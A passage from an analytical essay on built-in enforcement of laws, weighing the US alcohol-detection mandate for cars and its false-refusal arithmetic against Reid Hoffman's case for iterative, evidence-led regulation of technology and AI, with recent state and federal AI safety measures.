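Even a very accurate sensor would stop many sober people, because sober drivers vastly outnumber drunk ones. The following example is illustrative, but its inputs are official. NHTSA cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips a year and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020, which works out at about 560 impaired drivers in every million starts. The agency has not settled on a required accuracy, but it discusses a figure of 99.9 per cent. If the sensor is right that often about both groups, a million starts look like this:

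| Driver | Starts | Car refuses | Car allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired | 560 | 559 | 1 |
| Sober | 999,440 | 999 | 998,441 |

The car refuses 1,558 drivers, of whom 999 (64 per cent) are sober. The inputs are rough, since they come from different years and one episode may include several trips. If impaired driving were four times as common, about 31 per cent of refusals would still be mistakes. At the official rates, limiting mistakes to one refusal in ten would require a sensor that is wrong about only one sober start in 16,000. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close even to 99.9 per cent accuracy.

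A sensor that is 99.9 per cent accurate would wrongly refuse a sober person who drives three times a day about once a year. If every car in the country had one, there would be about 227 million wrongful refusals a year. NHTSA's figure of "millions to tens of millions" of errors is too low for the whole fleet but might fit the early years, when few cars would have the sensor.

On a plain count of costs and benefits, the lock could still be worth having even if most of its refusals were wrong. NHTSA puts the full social cost of a road death at about $14.1 million, so preventing 10,000 deaths a year would be worth about $141 billion, or about $620 for each of the 227 million mistakes. Most refusals would presumably cost a sober driver much less than that, in a late arrival or a taxi fare. People may still object that it is unfair to be stopped for something they haven't done, and this calculation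 doesn't address that objection.

### The "kill switch" fight in Congress

Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", which blurs the difference between a car that will not move because of its own sensor and one that someone else can shut down remotely. The statute requires only the first. According to MADD (2026), the law does not authorise remote shutdown, tracking or police access to driver data. Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* also rejects the rumour.

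The fear still has some basis. A law that does not authorise data-sharing does not necessarily forbid it. By MADD's own account, the cheapest version would be an over-the-air software upgrade to cameras that cars already have. A manufacturer that can add a rule to a car this way can also change it overnight, which is Zittrain's worry about tethered appliances.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, that would have cut off money for the rule. According to Ratchet+Wrench's *Effort to Stop Kill Switch Technology in Vehicles Fails*, 57 Republicans joined 211 Democrats to defeat it. Opponents tried again with Roy's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-27*, which proposed to repeal the section outright. In June the House Appropriations Committee voted 33 to 26 for a funding block with a Democratic co-sponsor,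 Moran (2026) reported in *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. Under that amendment, the transportation secretary merely "may study" the technology. The committee then cleared the whole spending bill 34 to 27, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026), though a committee vote alone does not change the law.

All this is evidence against the claim that built-in rules lock in mistakes, at least when the rule is as visible as a car that won't start. Legislators have been trying to undo this rule even though no car has it yet. A rule hidden in software, the kind Lessig warned about, would be unlikely to provoke five years of argument.

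Representative Scott Perry of Pennsylvania complained in the January debate that the mandate punishes everybody for the crimes of a few. He and Massie noted that 31 states already use ignition interlocks, breath-test devices that courts typically impose on convicted drunk drivers. NHTSA calls interlocks proven for drivers with a previous conviction. They do not affect other drivers, but they are installed too late to protect the victims of a first offence.

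### Disobedience, blame and appeal

Günther would probably accept the alcohol lock and Cheng would keep the police, so they disagree less about drunk driving than about law in general. Günther thinks the ability to break a rule is part of being a responsible citizen, so every new lock needs a justification. Cheng is puzzled that legislatures pass up structural solutions he considers clearly better. Günther's position is more convincing for laws that people seriously dispute, because lawmakers can learn from disobedience there, while Cheng's is more convincing where nearly everyone accepts the law and breaking it endangers strangers.

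It is also unclear who is responsible when a lock wrongly stops someone from driving. A sober nurse who misses a shift because the car won't start could blame the manufacturer, but the manufacturer could say that it followed NHTSA's standard, and NHTSA could say that Congress ordered one. Morse explores a possible solution in a thought experiment, without endorsing it. She imagines timekeeping software that leaves out two fifteen-minute breaks a day, costing a minimum-wage worker about $1,000 a year. Today each worker or employer fights a separate case. If the government could instead hold the software's maker liable for the same error across ten million workers, the maker would owe $10 billion, which would give it a strong incentive to get the law right.

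Carmakers could face similar liability for wrongful refusals. At even $10 each, 227 million wrongful refusals would cost $2.3 billion a year. But a company that paid only for stopping sober drivers would make its sensor lenient, so it would also need to be liable for the drunk drivers it let through. Morse also warns that central liability can take control of a claim away from the person who was wronged.

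Massie asked the House "how do you appeal your sentence" once the car has stopped you from driving. "Sentence" is an exaggeration, but a driver stranded by the car doesn't get the lawyer and judge that an arrested driver would. The history of the breathalyser is discouraging too. Schneier and Penney report that American courts have found serious flaws in the devices, and that defendants have often failed to get the source code or have fought for years to see it.

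A useful appeal has to happen in the car, while the driver is waiting to leave. The simplest kind is a second test. If the car refused only drivers who failed twice, and the two errors were independent, wrongful refusals would fall from 999 in a million starts to about one, and the car would still stop nearly all the drunk drivers. In practice, the errors would often share a cause, since a drunk passenger's breath that caused one false reading would probably cause another.

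The car would also need an override for emergencies, and some drunk drivers would use it. The car could record each use so that a court could later ask for an explanation. Drivers would regain the choice to break the law and the chance to explain their reasons to a judge, but the car would have to keep the kind of record that MADD has promised it will not keep.

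## Does built-in enforcement fit Hoffman's case for flexible regulation?

Hoffman thinks governments should usually see what harm a new technology does before they write rules for it. By contrast, a car that won't start for a drunk driver prevents a trip because it might cause harm. Both ideas are in *Superagency*, but someone who holds the first has no obvious reason to welcome the second.

### Rules that follow the evidence

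In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, the libertarian writer Adam Thierer describes a basic split in technology policy over "the permission question" of whether inventors must get officials' approval before releasing their inventions. Under the precautionary principle, they need approval and must first prove that the invention will do no harm. Under permissionless innovation, they can release it by default, and governments deal with harms as they appear.

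Hoffman leans strongly towards permissionless innovation. His method is iterative deployment, a term he takes from OpenAI, in which a company releases a product, watches what people do with it and corrects it. In the book's introduction, Hoffman says this "favors flexibility over some grand master plan", and he has little faith in "prohibitions, pauses, and other efforts to micro-manage who gets to do what". Hoffman and Beato also want developers to test AI systems against benchmarks before legislators draft new laws.

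He explained what this would mean for governments in *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?*, a Council on Foreign Relations talk in January 2025, the week the book came out. He used cars as his model. Companies sold them for decades before governments required seatbelts. Regulators insisted despite the industry's resistance, and Hoffman thinks they were right. He likes that they responded to what was happening on the roads instead of trying to imagine everything that could go wrong. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) also presents American car regulation as a model of "agile governance". That praise seems generous, given how long the alcohol rule has taken.

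Hoffman's most detailed example in the talk was how to keep social media from spreading footage of terrorist attacks in ways that encourage more of them. He would charge platforms according to how many people saw the footage, rather than order something like a fifteen-minute delay, which he said would be a regulator's instinct. A platform would pay little for a single showing, more once 10,000 people had seen the footage, and more again at 100,000. The company's auditors would check the view counts, and its engineers could choose how to keep them down.

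A compulsory fifteen-minute delay is code in Lessig's sense, and Hoffman rejects it. He would rather charge companies for the harm and let them design the code. For drunk driving, that would mean charging carmakers for every alcohol-related crash in their cars and letting them choose among locks, warnings and anything else that worked. The 2021 statute is a compromise, since it orders carmakers to act but lets them choose which sensors to use.

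### What he would restrict in advance

Hoffman wants more from government than Thierer does. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, describe Thierer's approach as limiting the state to enforcing existing laws and encouraging the industry to regulate itself. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump had just revoked, as "very well developed and handled". He liked how officials had brought in the leading labs and pressed them on security plans and red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). He wanted every company to have a safety plan and be able to tell officials, if they called, which bad outcomes it was trying to prevent, what it had done about them and what it was learning.

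He also said he would start with terrorists, criminals and rogue states, because they could do so much damage. That made him cautious about companies publishing model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained AI system behaves. Hoffman sat on the board of Mozilla, which makes open-source software, for eleven years, and he still thinks open source is good for safety because outsiders can inspect it. But he argued that publishing weights brings no such benefit, while anyone who downloads them can rework the model to give advice on making anthrax. He overstates the lack of benefit, since researchers do learn a good deal from studying open models. His argument about anthrax follows the precautionary principle, because he doesn't require evidence of an actual attack before urging caution.

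Hoffman hinted at this earlier, in May 2023. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI (Ep. 183)*, he said society "shouldn't necessarily allow autonomous bots" to operate while their safety was uncertain. He meant programs that could earn money and keep themselves running, so his use of AI agents for tasks on his own laptop by 2025 doesn't contradict that statement.

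In later interviews, Hoffman kept the general rule but added exceptions. In late 2025 he debated Aza Raskin, a prominent critic of the technology industry, in the Center for Humane Technology's *FEED DROP*. Hoffman called letters demanding a pause in AI development "frankly dumb", because only careful developers would stop. But when Raskin asked for serious transparency laws, Hoffman agreed "1000%". He said companies should have to answer a set list of questions, at first to the government, which could then decide whether to publish the answers. He was most willing to accept firm rules where children use the technology. When asked in Masters of Scale's *AI’s new tune, Davos & the need for CEO courage*, from January 2026, whether AI was any closer to having its seatbelts, he said "Not really", then suggested more protection for children, citing sexualised images made with xAI's Grok.

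In June 2026, Anthropic had just had to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models after the American government intervened over security concerns. Hoffman, who invests in both Anthropic and OpenAI, told Masters of Scale that the state should step in against threats such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. But he objected that officials seemed to be following no principle and had not explained why they had acted against one company and not others. In *The Future of Work Is Here* (2026), a conversation with California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released the same week, he still opposed pauses and the precautionary principle but allowed that "sometimes you slow down on the curve."

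### Precaution on every trip

Hoffman discusses regulation mostly in interviews and the locked car in the book, so how they fit together has to be inferred. For a legislature, the alcohol lock is much like the seatbelt. Drunk drivers have been killing people for about as long as there have been cars, and governments have counted the deaths for decades. A rule requiring the lock would respond to harm already observed, as Hoffman wants.

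Drivers, however, can't start any trip until the car has established that they are safe to drive. Thierer's question about whether inventors should need permission therefore applies here to drivers. The ordinary drunk-driving offence is already somewhat precautionary, since the police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, but only after the driver has chosen to set off.

This doesn't make Hoffman inconsistent. His main argument against precaution is that nobody can foresee what a new technology will be good for, so a ban may prevent unknown benefits. That argument doesn't apply to drunk driving, which has no undiscovered benefits. But he also dislikes rules that micro-manage who gets to do what, and an alcohol lock controls who can drive each time someone tries to start the car.

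The harder problem is that a rule can be flexible in more than one way, and building it into a car makes it easier to revise but leaves less room for exceptions. When Hoffman calls for flexible regulation, he mostly means that people should be able to change a rule when the evidence changes. Software is very good for this, since a manufacturer can update a million cars overnight, while Congress may take years to amend a statute. But people apply statutes, and a prosecutor or jury could make an exception for the man driving his bleeding wife to hospital, which a sensor could not do.

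In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson argues that lawmakers keep responding to new technologies with "bespoke but brittle rules", and that American agencies now face so much procedure that they often avoid updating existing ones. Hoffman would probably agree. But Dickinson's remedy is to rely on old, general laws, such as liability for causing injury, which judges adapt case by case. When built-in enforcement works, hardly any cases reach a judge, so judges have little chance to adapt the law.

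AI might restore some of the lost discretion. Hoffman told Newsom that he approved of Anthropic's decision to publish its constitution, the principles on which it trains its models, because outsiders can read them and suggest changes. A car running such a model could take into account the explanation of the man with the bleeding wife. But it would also have to assess plausible excuses from drunk drivers, and its makers couldn't be certain which explanations it would accept. Drivers would get some leniency, but without the predictability that Hoffman wanted from the government in June.

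### Treating the lock as a trial

The best way to reconcile the locked car with Hoffman's general view is to treat the lock as a product. A government could put it in a few thousand official cars, or offer cheaper insurance to volunteers. It would publish how many crashes occurred and how many sober drivers were stranded, and then improve the lock, extend it or drop it. Hoffman made a similar argument about AI medical assistants in January 2026. He said regulators should work out how many errors are acceptable, but "we can only begin to understand that once we begin to deploy it".

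NHTSA has done more or less the opposite with alcohol sensors. It is waiting for a product accurate enough to require, and people die in the meantime. Hoffman blames delays in medical AI for similar suffering, and he could fairly say the same about the sensors.

Hoffman's seatbelt story leaves out the ignition interlock. For the 1974 model year, federal regulators effectively made carmakers fit most new cars with a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers hated it, and within about a year Congress banned the requirement in the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974. States later turned to fines, beginning with New York in 1984. This is a good example of trying a rule and revising it, but it is much less encouraging for built-in enforcement, because the public came to accept seatbelts and fines but rejected the interlock.

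Trials can measure crashes and wrongful refusals, but they still can't easily detect the damage that worries Hoffman and Beato most, a slow decline in people's willingness to obey laws they could break. That decline would take years and might come from dozens of built-in rules together, so each rule could do well in its own trial while nobody measured the combined effect.

Locks also limit what people can do with a product, which reduces the evidence developers get from iterative deployment. They use that method to learn how people use a product, including in ways nobody expected. Congress heard about the seatbelt interlock because it annoyed nearly everyone who bought a new car. Madison Square Garden's ban affected only lawyers at certain firms, who had a much harder time getting it changed.

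It also matters who makes the revisions. Suppose a carmaker, worried about lawsuits, lowers the alcohol threshold in its cars overnight from 0.08 to 0.05. Its customers now live under a stricter law that no legislature voted for. But if every such change needs a public vote, the software loses most of its advantage over a statute. A decent compromise for alcohol is to fix the limit by statute and let manufacturers change only how accurately their cars measure alcohol. That wouldn't work for a camera that looks for signs of impairment, because its software contains both the limit and the measurement.

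Built-in rules can also discourage conduct without blocking it. Raskin suggested to Hoffman that a new democratic body could rank social media companies by the harm they do, for example to children's mental health, and slow the worst companies' sites by 100 to 400 milliseconds. He cited Amazon's finding that every extra 100 milliseconds of loading time cost it 1 per cent of revenue. The delay would work like Lessig's speed bump, and users could still visit the site. Like Hoffman's scale of charges, it would rise with the harm and let the company choose the remedy. Raskin admitted that he would not want either political party to control such a system.

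### When the company writes the rule

AI companies already make rules of this kind without a legislature. In *How we regulate AI could decide the next century*, a November 2025 episode of his podcast Possible, Hoffman and his co-host Aria Finger discussed the limits OpenAI had set on medical, legal and financial advice. A company can put such a limit in its terms of use, which a customer can ignore, or train the model to refuse. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 barred tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional took part, but the company said ChatGPT would behave as before. So the rule was closer to an ordinary law than to built-in enforcement. If OpenAI had trained the model to refuse, a sick person without a doctor would have had no one to appeal to, though they could have tried another company's chatbot.

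Hoffman complains that the law makes companies too timid. He wants a safe harbour that would protect a company from lawsuits if its medical assistant reminds people that it isn't a doctor and that they should see one if they can. He told Raskin that with the right liability laws, developers could put a medical assistant on every phone within months, and that it might reach five billion people. He compared an Illinois law against AI therapists to a ban on power looms.

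This is in tension with his plan for terrorist footage, which would make companies pay for harm so that they would find ways to prevent it. In medicine, he wants to relieve companies of some of the cost of harm so that they will release the product. He could answer that a medical assistant helps most of its users, while terrorist footage helps nobody. That may well be true, but it means weighing benefits before the evidence is available, which he thinks regulators do badly.

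Raskin said that only the AI companies could find out how many suicides their chatbots have prevented or caused, and that they have good reason not to look, because whatever they find could be used against them in court. A safe harbour might help if companies had to count and report their errors to qualify for it. Without that condition, it would protect the companies, and everyone else would know no more than they do now.

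### What the critics say

Hoffman and Beato defend their tolerance of risk by comparing AI rules with laws against robbery, which reduce muggings but don't end them. "No regulation can completely eliminate the risk of some unfortunate thing happening," they write. The Kirkus reviewer objects that these are "vastly different domains" with different risks. The objection is right, though the review doesn't explain why the difference matters. One reason is scale, since a robber attacks a few people while a fault in a popular AI model can affect millions. The comparison also fits "Law Is Code" badly. Robbery laws leave some risk because people can break them, while built-in enforcement, like a lock, is meant to stop people from breaking the rule.

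In Future of Being Human's *AI and the lure of permissionless innovation*, Andrew Maynard, who studies risk and new technology at Arizona State University, reverses the book's subtitle by asking what could possibly go wrong "as we prize the guardrails of responsibility off" AI. The Digital Speaker's *AI Without a Safety Net*, a short comment on his essay, adds that a "fix later" approach fails when a mistake is irreversible. This is a serious objection, because iterative deployment works only if someone can correct the error. Hoffman accepts this for anthrax and attacks on the power grid. But to make such exceptions, he has to predict which harms will be irreversible, and he argues against precaution because such predictions are usually poor.

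### Lessig's bill and the laws that followed

Lessig wanted AI legislation sooner. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) urged California to pass Senate Bill 1047. According to TIME, the bill would have required developers of large models to test them rigorously for dangerous capabilities. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. The four professors called it the "bare minimum" and argued that voluntary promises could not be enough when companies had such large incentives to cut corners. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

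Lessig had argued since 1999 that the public needs some check on the private companies that write code, so his signature is no surprise. The bill was also not precautionary in Thierer's sense because, as the letter points out, developers would have assessed the risks themselves and would not have needed a licence or anyone's permission. Hoffman also wants safety plans and testing, but in January 2025 he expected most companies to do this work without being required to. Lessig was prepared to make it compulsory before any disaster had happened.

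Lawmakers have since required much of what Hoffman asked for. The state rules in this table come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the federal deadlines from Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Safety plan | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman's proposals | Made in 2025 | One the company can explain when asked | Audits, and answers to government questions |
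| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published | Incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published | Reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed September 2026 | Internal safety teams; minimum standards for controls due by January 31, 2027 | External auditors by December 31, 2026 |

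The two state laws require more openness than Hoffman proposed, because they make companies publish their plans, while he would have let the government see the answers first. Illinois comes closest to him on audits. Its new law will require independent audits every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

None of this tests his idea of charging companies in proportion to harm. New York caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, and its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a company's annual revenue. But the laws can produce evidence. Developers that have to report serious incidents can't as easily avoid looking for them, and regulators who want to respond to observed harm can use the reports.

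The measures also mostly let companies decide what their models will refuse to do, which makes them closer in that respect to Hoffman's scale of charges than to the locked car. Hoffman has said little about the details of the measures. In June, just after he called transparency "the beginning", Newsom brought up SB 53 but moved on to Elon Musk and Sam Altman in the same question, and Hoffman's answer was about them.
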